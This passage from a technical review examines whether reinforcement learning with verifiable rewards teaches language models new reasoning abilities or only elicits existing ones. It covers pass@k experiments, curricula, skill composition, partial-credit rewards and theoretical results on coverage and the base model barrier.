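By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by training it on R1's outputs, solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. So post-training can teach a model of this size to solve problems that its base version can't, if a stronger model supplies the solutions.

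*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a clear case of elicitation. The experiment used 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model solved after reinforcement learning but got wrong before it, when always choosing the most probable token. When sampled at random, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts and was right about 24% of the time on a single attempt. The paper also found that longer training produced a modest gain in reasoning and a much larger one in formatting.

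### Guesses, variety and small runs

A model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, and this is more likely to happen at least once when $k$ is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions. On GSM8K, they took the problems that each model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could guess without any working. Among the hardest remaining problems, the base model had a sound solution in five of six clear cases and the trained model in four of six. The AIME sample is tiny, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every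 test.

Loss of variety is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's answers, so extra attempts may only repeat the same approach. A trained model could therefore reason better and still lose at large $k$. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, until its output was as random as the base model's. The trained model improved a little but still did worse than the base model.

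However, matching the randomness of tokens doesn't restore the variety of approaches. Wu and colleagues found that some models choose tokens more randomly after RLVR, while their final answers become more alike. They also counted the individual questions that changed, which is more informative than seeing where the pass@$k$ curves cross. Some questions gained a correct answer after training and more lost one, so the change in pass@$k$ at a large $k$ is the net of a real gain and a larger loss.

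*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) includes an experiment that measured only gains. It set aside problems the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. A fair number became solvable, even though pass@256 over all problems can fall. When training used problems of a single difficulty level, easier problems could cause larger declines in pass@256, while the hardest raised it above the base model's level.

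Tests of this kind select some problems that the base model failed only through bad luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will usually fail 256 times in a row, but without any training it has a 23% chance of solving the problem in a second run of 256 attempts. A fair comparison would therefore give the base model a second run too.

Pass@256 kept falling when Yue and colleagues continued one run to 450 steps, which addresses the remaining objection, that the training runs were short. Increasing the number of answers per question from 8 to 32 helped slightly, but the trained model still did not overtake the base model. In later slides, they report the same pattern in a preliminary check on Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral with reasoning scores near the best of its time. They limit the claim to "current RLVR" in open research and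 list possible ways past the limit, including more training, better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, and tools.

### Longer training and a little help

In 2025 Liu, Diao and colleagues tested the first of those in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and included kinds of reasoning task that were new to it. On many tasks the starting model never produced a correct answer, however often they sampled it, while the trained model was right every time. The starting model's true success rate on those tasks may have been slightly above zero, but luck can't explain the trained model's perfect scores, so for practical purposes it had gained an ability.

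Reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities because each update changes the distribution from which the model samples next. After improving on easier problems, the model can become able to solve one that it could not solve at the start, and training can then reinforce its first correct answer. Sampling the base model a thousand times cannot reproduce this process, because the base model does not change between samples.

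In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues trained a model in three rounds. In each round, they first sampled the current model up to 256 times on every training problem to find out which problems it solved easily, rarely or not at all. They then trained it to imitate a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it barely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to suit the model's level.

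Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. Of 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a problem, the trained models solved 226. The totals imply that they also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. The net gain of 188 cannot be explained by selecting problems that the starting models had failed only by bad luck.

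Every round included some distillation, so the result cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The starting scores were also surprisingly low. One model, from DeepSeek, had already learned to imitate a reasoning model, yet it solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the required form. The results of ordinary RLVR also varied widely between models, which the average does not show. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

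### Teaching the parts and testing the whole

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model learned in pre-training, so several groups have built tasks for which they do know. Many of these tasks involve combining skills, which makes it harder to distinguish new abilities from old ones. Suppose a task takes 20 steps in a row and a model gets each step right half the time. The model can already do each step, but it completes the task only about once in a million attempts, so in practice it can't do the task. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time.

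In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model separate functions, such as $f$ and $g$, without showing it how to combine them, then used reinforcement learning on combined problems. The model learned to work out combinations it had not seen in training, such as $f(g(x))$. They report that the skill also carried over to a second task without reinforcement learning on that task's combined problems, provided that the model already knew the task's separate operations. Next-token training on the same data produced neither effect. According to a comment posted with the paper, more attempts narrowed the trained model's lead on easy problems but widened it on hard ones, which is the reverse of a crossing curve.

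*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested whether such a model learns to combine skills or only to write longer answers. It used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions differ in shape, so that $(a+b)\times(c+d)$ divides the work evenly, while $a-(b\times(c-d))$ is a chain nested on the right. Reinforcement learning improved results on games with more numbers and on shapes that had not come up in training, so the model had learned to reuse parts. It learned the even shapes first and found those nested to the right much harder, remaining unreliable on them even at the same depth.

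Other experiments found no such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost every case they failed on problems that needed both. They scored near zero on problems that called for a new strategy. Unlike Yuan and colleagues' training, this training never rewarded a combined solution, which may explain the difference in transfer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, but training on single skills did not reliably improve the combinations.

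*Composition-RL* (2026) shows the benefit on ordinary mathematics problems. The method joins two problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the other. When trained on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% instead of 40% on chains of three problems, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78% instead of 58%.

Rewarding combined solutions isn't always enough, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems, where each problem needed the result of the one before. All the models could solve the separate problems, and all were trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. The models that had earlier been trained to imitate some two-problem chains improved substantially, while the others made no progress. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

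### How common must a success be?

A simple explanation is that the second group of models never produced a correct chain, so there was nothing to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) quantifies this in a setting where the experimenters know the right action. A model learns a new action after enough groups of attempts in which that action succeeded. Experimenters can calculate the required number of groups before training, and it held across model sizes, learning rates and variants of GRPO.

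Qu tested the explanation with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three small models learned both operations almost perfectly. Before reinforcement learning, none of them solved any of 150 test problems that mixed the two, in 64 attempts at each. Qu also made versions trained on 100 or 300 worked examples that mixed the operations, then gave every version, including the originals, the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of test problems solved in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

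| Model | No worked mixtures | 100 worked mixtures | 300 worked mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6% → 45% | 75% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 5% → 31% | 19% → 87% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 48% | 55% → 98% | 96% → 99% |

The two Qwen models had mastered both parts but still did not improve. Gemma improved, although it had looked the same on the test problems before training. According to the logs, it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for learning to start. A forecast based only on the test problems would have been that Gemma would not improve either.

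The experiment also shows how hard it is to list what a model can do. Some versions learned the second operation only from worked mixtures. They used it correctly inside longer solutions but failed almost every time when Qu asked for it alone.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pre-training in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic word problems that each took 2 to 10 operations. They then applied GRPO to problems of different difficulty. An answer counted as right only if every step was right, which excluded lucky guesses.

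On problems like those in pre-training, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percentage points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could sometimes solve problems of that length, which Zhang and colleagues call its edge of competence. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard. These results explain much of the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics, which pre-training covers heavily, while the gains reported in ProRL and by Yuan and colleagues were on tasks that it covers little.

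A second experiment varied how much of the pre-training data covered a new subject, such as word problems about a school instead of a zoo. When the simplest problems on the new subject made up none or 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to that subject. When they made up 1%, or 100 million of 10 billion tokens, it succeeded, even on problems that required 20 operations.

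### Partial credit

All of these experiments reward only a finished answer, and a reward for partial success might help a model that never finishes one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two kinds of reward while varying how likely the model was to succeed before training. The simplest task was to produce a particular line from a film. When only the exact line was rewarded, a model that initially produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%, one that started at 0.5% reached 10%, and one that never produced it in 10,000 samples stayed at zero. The model that had stalled at 10% reached nearly 50% when the reward instead measured how close its text came to the line.

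Clay and colleagues repeated their comparison of sparse rewards and partial credit on one AIME problem. The starting model solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10%. Giving partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%, and some of the new solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. They conclude that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, and that good partial credit can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces.

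The data support the first half of that conclusion well, but they don't fully support the second, because a success rate of 3.9% is not close to zero. At that rate, 47% of GRPO's groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one right answer. The team also trained one version to avoid the right answer, so that it failed all 128 test attempts. Partial credit taught this version many of the intermediate steps, but it still never solved the problem. Factors other than starting probability also matter, since the film line went from 3.5% to 99.9% without any partial credit, while the AIME problem stuck at 10%.

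Partial credit also gives the model more to learn from. Someone had to know the solution to choose the five intermediate results, so the reward revealed part of the solution. In the general form of a bound, F now includes hints as well as a verdict. Developers can often supply hints for problems that people have already solved, but nobody knows which steps deserve credit in an open problem.

### Problems that stay unlearned

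Under outcome rewards, a correct sample is necessary, or nearly necessary, for a model to learn to solve a problem, but it isn't always sufficient. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) tracked training problems that a model at first solved less than 10% of the time, excluding those it never solved during training. The model's success rate improved smoothly on roughly half of the remaining problems. On the other half, the model still produced an occasional correct answer, but its success rate never rose above 10%. This happened with two Qwen models and a Llama model, all with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

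To test whether too few successes caused the gap, the team made sure that every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct one, reusing old answers where necessary. The gap remained. It also remained when they removed the KL penalty, sampled 64 answers per problem, or trained the model to imitate correct solutions from a stronger one. The last result suggests that the difficulty is not specific to reinforcement learning.

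Two measurements suggest why the model failed to learn some problems. Chen and colleagues computed the gradient from each problem's correct answers. For the unlearned problems, this gradient had little in common with the gradients for other problems, so progress on those did not carry over. They also had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning. Correct answers to unlearned problems often rested on bad arguments, and reinforcing such answers teaches the model nothing it can use again. In one, the model calculated the area of an irrelevant square but still arrived at the right volume.

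The team concludes that these models represent the problems badly and that reinforcement learning is poorly suited to fixing this. Training on similar problems or on sub-problems helped little. Models mid-trained on 20 billion tokens had gradients with more in common, which makes mid-training a plausible remedy, but the team did not measure whether the unlearned problems became learnable. The limit may also be weaker in larger models, which the team did not test.

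### What new mathematics shows

All the experiments so far use problems with known answers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Since nobody had written such a proof before, the models cannot have memorised one. The finished systems can therefore do mathematics that is new to everyone, so they do more than repeat their training text.

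*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* draws a stronger conclusion from similar earlier results, GPT-5.4 Pro's solutions to several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It argues that the system deserves credit for the resulting knowledge, just as evolution does for adaptations that no ancestor had. The paper compares RLVR to natural selection, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that knowledge grows by blind variation and selective retention. The model varies its answers, the checker selects among them, and training retains what worked.

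The analogy explains how repeated selection could lead far from the starting point, but it doesn't show that selection supplied the ability in a particular case. A finished system combines pre-training on much of the mathematical literature with mid-training, imitation and reinforcement learning, and often with tools and many parallel attempts. A proof could depend on any of these. Even without reinforcement learning, a large enough search with a proof checker would eventually find something new, because the checker can pick out a correct proof even if the model produces one very rarely.

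Separating the contributions would require giving the base model the same tools, checker and number of attempts. If the base model still failed to write the proof, the question would not be completely settled, because its chance of writing the proof would be above zero, though perhaps far too small for any search to succeed. An elicitation theorist could still say that the proof was "in" the base model, but no one could use that claim to predict what they could get out of the model.

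### Which findings conflict

Much of the literature is consistent once differences in starting points are taken into account. Yue and colleagues' base models could already solve most of the test problems in a few hundred attempts, so training could add little when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. Zhang and colleagues reproduced both that result and the opposite one with the same architecture by changing the difficulty of the problems. The rewards in *OMEGA* differed from those used by Yuan and colleagues. Clay and colleagues gave partial credit, which provides a model with information that an outcome reward does not, so their success is not a counterexample to a limit on outcome rewards. Theorems on coverage make some of these conditions exact.

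The conflict between Yuan and colleagues and *Select and Improve* is more serious. In both studies, models that already knew the parts were trained with reinforcement learning on combinations, but only one study reports that they learned to combine them. Gemma's six lucky problems suggest that the difference could come from successes too rare for a test to detect. Counting correct answers on the training problems before reinforcement learning, in both set-ups, would show whether that is the reason.

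Results also conflict on whether ordinary RLVR raises or lowers pass@k at large $k$. Pass@k fell in Yue and colleagues' longest run, but rose for Qwen3-8B in Cai and colleagues' comparison and for the early pre-training checkpoints that Bansal and colleagues trained directly. All three groups used outcome rewards on mathematics. Differences between the base models may explain the conflict, but nobody yet knows which property determines whether pass@k rises or falls.

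Chen and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* found that enough observed successes always led to learning in its simpler setting. If that held generally, Chen and colleagues' replayed answers should have worked, but they didn't. In the simpler setting, a winning action is the right action, whereas a correct answer in mathematics can come from a bad argument. If this explains the difference, the number of successes would predict learning only where the checker rewards sound reasoning, and most checkers look only at the final answer.

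## What has been proved about reinforcement learning's reach?

The experiments suggest that what a model can learn from reinforcement learning depends on how often it already succeeds. This is partly because, with GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that only a KL penalty, if there is one, can still change the model in that case. *I-SDPO* (2026) notes that the chance of such a group is $(1-p)^K$ for $K$ answers with a success rate of $p$. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 give any signal, so a run would need 63 groups on average, or about 1,000 answers, to find its first success. At a success rate of one in a million, it would need about a million answers.

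When a model never earns a reward, methods designed for that situation don't necessarily help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried several of them on a simple graph-search task, and they all failed.

The lemma covers only one update on one question. Training on other questions can still help, and a better algorithm might search differently. A theorem about reinforcement learning's reach must allow for these possibilities, so it needs a measure of the starting model and a precise definition of what the algorithm may do.

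### Coverage and prediction loss

Pre-training minimises prediction loss, so one might expect a model with a lower loss to be a better starting point. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why it may not be. Suppose that every question has one right answer. The loss on a question is then $-\log$ of the probability that the model gives to that answer. Two models can have the same average loss and very different prospects:

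| | Probability of the right answer | Average loss | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% on every question | 2.3 | 10% | more than 99.99% |
| Model B | 100% on nine questions in ten, one in ten billion on the rest | 2.3 | 90% | 90% |

Reinforcement learning can improve Model A on every question, even though Model B looks better at first. On the questions Model B fails, it produces no correct answers for training to reinforce.

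The coverage profile captures this difference. Let $\pi$ be a distribution that produces good answers, $\hat\pi$ the model, and $m$ the number of attempts. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_m = P_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge m\right].$$

The coverage profile is the share of good answers that the model makes at least $m$ times too rare, so lower is better. At $m = 100$ it is 0 for Model A and 10% for Model B. Prediction loss depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which answers are too rare, and an average can hide a small share of answers that the model almost never gives. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$m$ sampling to succeed. This method draws $m$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

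More encouragingly, the coverage principle is that next-token training improves coverage faster than the loss would suggest. The loss on a whole answer tends to grow with the answer's length, and it becomes infinite if the model gives a probability of zero to an answer that can occur. The best-fitting model may do this when a rare answer never occurs in the training data. Coverage barely falls in that case, because an answer absent from all $n$ training examples probably has a true frequency of no more than about $1/n$. The main theorem bounds the coverage profile without any explicit dependence on length, assuming that the model family can represent the distribution of the training data exactly.

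In a graph-reasoning experiment, the models kept getting closer to the data distribution on average, but their coverage sometimes got worse. With many attempts, coverage also predicted success better than average closeness did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. But the proof that good coverage is necessary applies to best-of-$m$ sampling, and the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear, according to the paper.

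### The cost of finding a hidden answer

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound for training itself. The goal is to get close to the best possible model under a KL penalty, the $\pi^*$ of the formula in the first section. Their measure of the starting model is the coverage coefficient

$$C = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

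the largest factor by which any answer has to become more probable. If a base model gives the only right answer one time in a thousand and the target model gives it 96% of the time, $C$ is 960.

The theorem counts two things separately: the answers that the algorithm samples and the answers that it has graded. The models it considers have the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi\rangle/\lambda}$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features of the answer and $\theta$ holds the $d$ numbers that training can change. The algorithm may sample from any model of this form, but it learns an answer's features only by sampling that answer. Rewards differ by at most 1. An algorithm that works on every such problem with a coverage coefficient of up to $C$ must then either have at least an eighth of all possible answers graded, or draw a number of samples of at least the order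 of

$$\min\left\{e^{\lambda^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\lambda)},\; C\right\}.$$

The proof uses a problem in which the algorithm must find one high-reward answer among many others. The algorithm can sample the base model about $C$ times, or try different values of $\theta$ until one makes the answer likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in $d$. The middle term comes from the penalty. The optimal model can make an answer at most $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as probable as the base model does, so a heavy penalty keeps $C$ small. With many features and a light penalty, $C$ is the smallest of the three terms and sets the bound.

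How severe this is depends on the size of $C$. A coefficient of a million means roughly a million samples, which a large training run can draw. The required number becomes impractical when the base model gives the answer an astronomically small probability.

The number of graded answers can stay small even when $C$ is large. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many answers but has a pair graded only if its features differ enough from those of the pairs already graded. This would help where each grade needs an expert's time or a slow proof check. No algorithm can remove the dependence of the number of samples on $C$, but for SpannerSampling that number is only polynomial in $C$. The finished model may also need about $C$ samples from the base model for every answer it gives.

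The same paper describes a case in which training can need less search. Suppose the optimal model makes each right token twice as probable as the base model does. The coefficient is 2 for a single token, but $2^{20}$, about a million, for 20 tokens. If a linear function of the features describes the best choice at every token, another algorithm can work backwards from the last token, and the amount of search it needs depends on the single-token coefficient rather than the 20-token one. This algorithm still gets rewards only for complete answers, so outcome rewards do not always make the search exponential in the length of the answer, although the condition on the features is strong.

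### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, ask what policy-gradient training can reach on questions where the base model is good, and on questions where it is hopeless. Their answers have $N$ tokens, with $k$ possible tokens at each position (so $k$ is no longer the number of attempts, as it was in pass@k). The model is linear and autoregressive, which means that it picks one token at a time by a weighted sum of features:

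$$p_w(y_i\mid x,y_{1:i-1}) = \frac{e^{\langle w,\,\phi(x,y_{1:i-1},y_i)\rangle}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\langle w,\,\phi(x,y_{1:i-1},y')\rangle}}.$$

In a real model, the layers below the last would compute the features $\phi$ from the prompt and the text so far. Here $\phi$ is frozen, and training changes only the weights $w$. Each prompt has one right answer, and only that exact sequence of tokens earns a reward.

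Under the margin assumption, some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 scores the right next token at least $\gamma$ higher than any other whenever the earlier tokens are right. Multiplying $w^*$ by a large enough number brings the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired. The model can therefore represent a nearly perfect solution, so any failure must come from training not finding it.

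Suppose the base model gives the right answer to a prompt with probability $\alpha$. Training can raise this to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

reward queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method first checks an answer from the current model. If it is wrong, the method draws further answers, half from the base model and half at random, until one is right or a limit is reached. It needs roughly $1/\gamma^2$ such corrections, each costing about $1/\alpha$ attempts, and most of the other queries go on checking answers that were already right. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the formula gives 20,000 queries. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, it gives 100 million.

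A developer usually cares about the error rate over all prompts. To analyze it, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile $Q(\varepsilon)$. The base model's chance of answering correctly is below $Q(\varepsilon)$ for a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts. To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the model can fail on roughly that share of the prompts but must learn the rest, so $1/Q(\varepsilon)$ replaces $1/\alpha$ in the formula.

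Suppose a base model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly at least 1% of the time and answers another 8 correctly one time in a million. On the last 2, it does no better than picking at random from ten tokens at each of 20 positions.

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Attempts per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 in 100 | about 100 |
| 5% | 1 in a million | about a million |
| 1% | 1 in $10^{20}$ | about $10^{20}$ |

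At a billion attempts a second, $10^{20}$ attempts would take about 3,000 years.

The lower bound shows that a better algorithm would not avoid this. For some tasks, every learner that finds out only whether complete answers are right needs on the order of $1/(Q(\varepsilon)\gamma^2)$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, even if it does not use policy gradients. If the base model is no better than choosing tokens at random on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts, the number of queries grows as $k^N$.

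A further theorem shows that better pre-training cannot remove this limit in the worst case. There are tasks on which any pre-trained model of this linear kind has a likelihood quantile of at most $k^{-N}$ if it is trained on fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ worked examples. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards then needs exponentially large resources on these tasks. With many more examples, ordinary pre-training already reaches an error of about $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning has little left to add. This result is called the base model barrier.

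The theorem describes tasks that a model, after pre-training, either has mastered or does no better at than random typing. DeepSeek's results are consistent with the theorem because their base model already got 15.6% on the AIME before reinforcement learning, so it had plenty of successes to reinforce.

An experiment with artificial data illustrates the barrier. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and each answer had 128 tokens. On 4 of the clusters, the base model's chance of a right answer was below one in a trillion. Training with outcome rewards never improved the model's performance on those 4. The run sampled about 4 million answers in total, so there was almost no chance that it would produce a right answer for any of those clusters.

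The check on real models is weaker evidence. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 answers to each MATH500 problem from Qwen3-8B and from its base model. The post-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile over most of the range, but both had a quantile of zero on the hardest problems. They suggest that post-training had not extended the model's support. However, a model with a 4% chance of solving a problem could plausibly fail 64 times in a row, and 4% is far above the success rate of random typing and easily high enough for reinforcement learning to work. The sampling settings also cut off unlikely tokens, which could turn a small chance of success into none.

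### Feedback on every token

The barrier falls if the learner gets a perfect process reward, which tells it after each token whether the answer is right so far. Guessing a 20-digit number is a good comparison. Someone who hears only whether the whole number is right may need $10^{20}$ guesses. Someone who hears after each digit whether it is right needs at most 10 guesses per digit, or 200 in all. In the theorem, the worst-case number of reward queries falls from about

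$$\frac{k^N + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2} \quad\text{to about}\quad \frac{Nk + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $k = 10$, $N = 20$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is a fall from $10^{22}$ queries to 30,000.

Process rewards also require much less of the base model, which only has to give the correct next token a fair chance when the text so far is correct. If a model gives each correct token of a 20-token answer a 10% chance, it has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of producing the whole answer, but with process rewards it needs only about 10 attempts at each position. In the artificial experiment, process rewards improved the four clusters on which outcome rewards had failed. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves an exponential gap between feedback on outcomes and feedback on steps, so the effect is not limited to this linear model.

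The saving depends on a reward that identifies the one right continuation at every point. Supplying such a reward more or less amounts to dictating the solution, much as giving partial credit does in Clay and colleagues' experiments. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn an accurate process reward efficiently. Training a reward model on complete answers does not avoid their lower bound for outcome rewards, because queries to that model count as well.

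### When a final verdict is enough

Outcome rewards can teach long chains of reasoning if each right step makes success more likely. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study a model that picks one of a fixed set of skills at each of $S$ steps. Training changes how often it picks each skill but not the skills themselves. For every skill and step they define the task-advantage ratio,

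$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{the model picks this skill here})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{it picks another})}.$$

On average, training makes the choice more common if $\rho$ is above 1 and less common if below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step throughout training, the number of updates needed grows only as $S^2$. A model with a 50% chance of recovering from each mistake meets this condition, because a right choice then doubles the model's chance of success.

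Parity problems are the opposite case. The task is to work out whether the bits in an unknown selection multiply to plus one or minus one. Any wrong selection gives the right answer half the time, so choosing correctly whether to include one bit helps only if all the other choices are right. With 20 bits and a base model that chooses at random, one correct choice raises the chance of success by only one part in 524,288, and learning is exponentially slow. Barzilai and colleagues think ordinary reasoning problems are rarely like this, because a wrong step usually lowers the chance of a right answer.

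The $S^2$ figure counts only updates, however, and leaves out the sampling needed to get successful answers to learn from. If the model starts with a 50% chance of choosing the right skill at each step and a 50% chance of recovering from each mistake, its initial success rate over $S$ steps is $0.75^S$, which is 0.3% for 20 steps and about three in ten trillion for 100. Finding a first success is therefore still a problem for long enough chains.

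They also show that training can go wrong when successes are common. In one example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two digits. The checker always accepts "1 1", but accepts "2 2" only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model initially writes 1 with probability $p$ at each position. Starting with 1 then succeeds with probability $p$, and starting with 2 succeeds with probability $(1-p)/2$, so training favours starting with 1 only if $p$ is above one third. Below that, the model settles on "2 2" and stays right only half the time, although always writing "1 1" would succeed every time. Sampling more answers would not help, because the rewards lead the model to the worse strategy.

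### Assumptions that practice breaks

These theorems hold for simplified models, and the simplifications differ in how far they are from real training.

| Assumption | Where it is used | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features or skills | Foster and colleagues, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, Barzilai and colleagues | Large runs usually adjust the whole network |
| One right answer | Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu; the hard case in Foster and colleagues | Many different solutions usually pass the checker |
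| Worst-case tasks | Both lower bounds | Real tasks have structure, but nobody has measured how much it helps |
| Reward seen only as a black box | Both lower bounds | Developers can also use error messages, hints and worked solutions |
| Prompts that arrive at random | Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu | Developers choose the problems and their order |

Random typing is far less likely to succeed when only one answer is right. If a trillion of the $10^{20}$ possible answers would pass the checker, it would succeed one time in 100 million, which is rare but within reach of a large run. Chen, Huang and colleagues similarly point out that, for reasoning models, coverage of the final answer is never worse than coverage of a particular chain of reasoning, and can be much better.

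Treating a network's features as frozen may be a fair approximation in some cases. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a deep network sometimes changes it almost as if its features were frozen. Assuming this of the long training runs that now take up much of developers' computing power would be risky.

The choice of problems matters because success on easier problems might help a model learn to solve harder ones, as it seemed to in ProRL and in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. Theory does not yet cover this possibility. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that concentrating on prompts the model gets wrong saves effort, but its results for RLVR keep the reference model and its coverage fixed. It leaves open whether training on easier problems can build coverage of harder ones.

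The positive results of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu and of *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* both assume a checker that is never wrong. This favours reinforcement learning, because real checkers make mistakes. Even a lower bound without any of these gaps would apply only to the number of queries of a certain kind, so it would not limit every kind of training.

### Giving the model the current state

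Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, propose giving the model a Markov state, a summary that contains everything relevant to future decisions. In chess, the current position is a Markov state, since a player hardly ever needs the list of moves that led to it. Language models usually work from the whole history of their own output instead. Many histories can lead to the same position, so a model given only histories has to learn the same thing many times.

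They illustrate this with a combination lock that has ten states and two actions. The right action moves to the next state, and the wrong one goes back to the start. A small neural network that saw the current state learned the combination within 30,000 steps, but one that saw only its past actions had still not opened the lock after 800,000.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle, first briefly by imitation and then with GRPO, rewarding only solved puzzles. One version was given the initial board and its own moves, another only the current board, and a third both. The table shows pass@128 before and after reinforcement learning.

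| Puzzle | Moves only | Current board only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98% → 97% | 100% → 98% | 96% → 96% |
| Sokoban | 22% → 4% | 28% → 81% | 61% → 67% |
| Futoshiki | 5% → 7% | 11% → 85% | 20% → 55% |

For the version that saw only the current board, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 far above its starting level on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequalities. On Futoshiki puzzles harder than those in training, that version solved none in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and 53% afterwards. Its pass@128 fell slightly on Sudoku, where it was already near 100%. A smaller Qwen model also lost a little on Sudoku and Futoshiki, where it too had started near 100%.

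Yuan and Xie support the idea with two guarantees. For a task with $H$ steps, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

$$H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H D\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_P.$$

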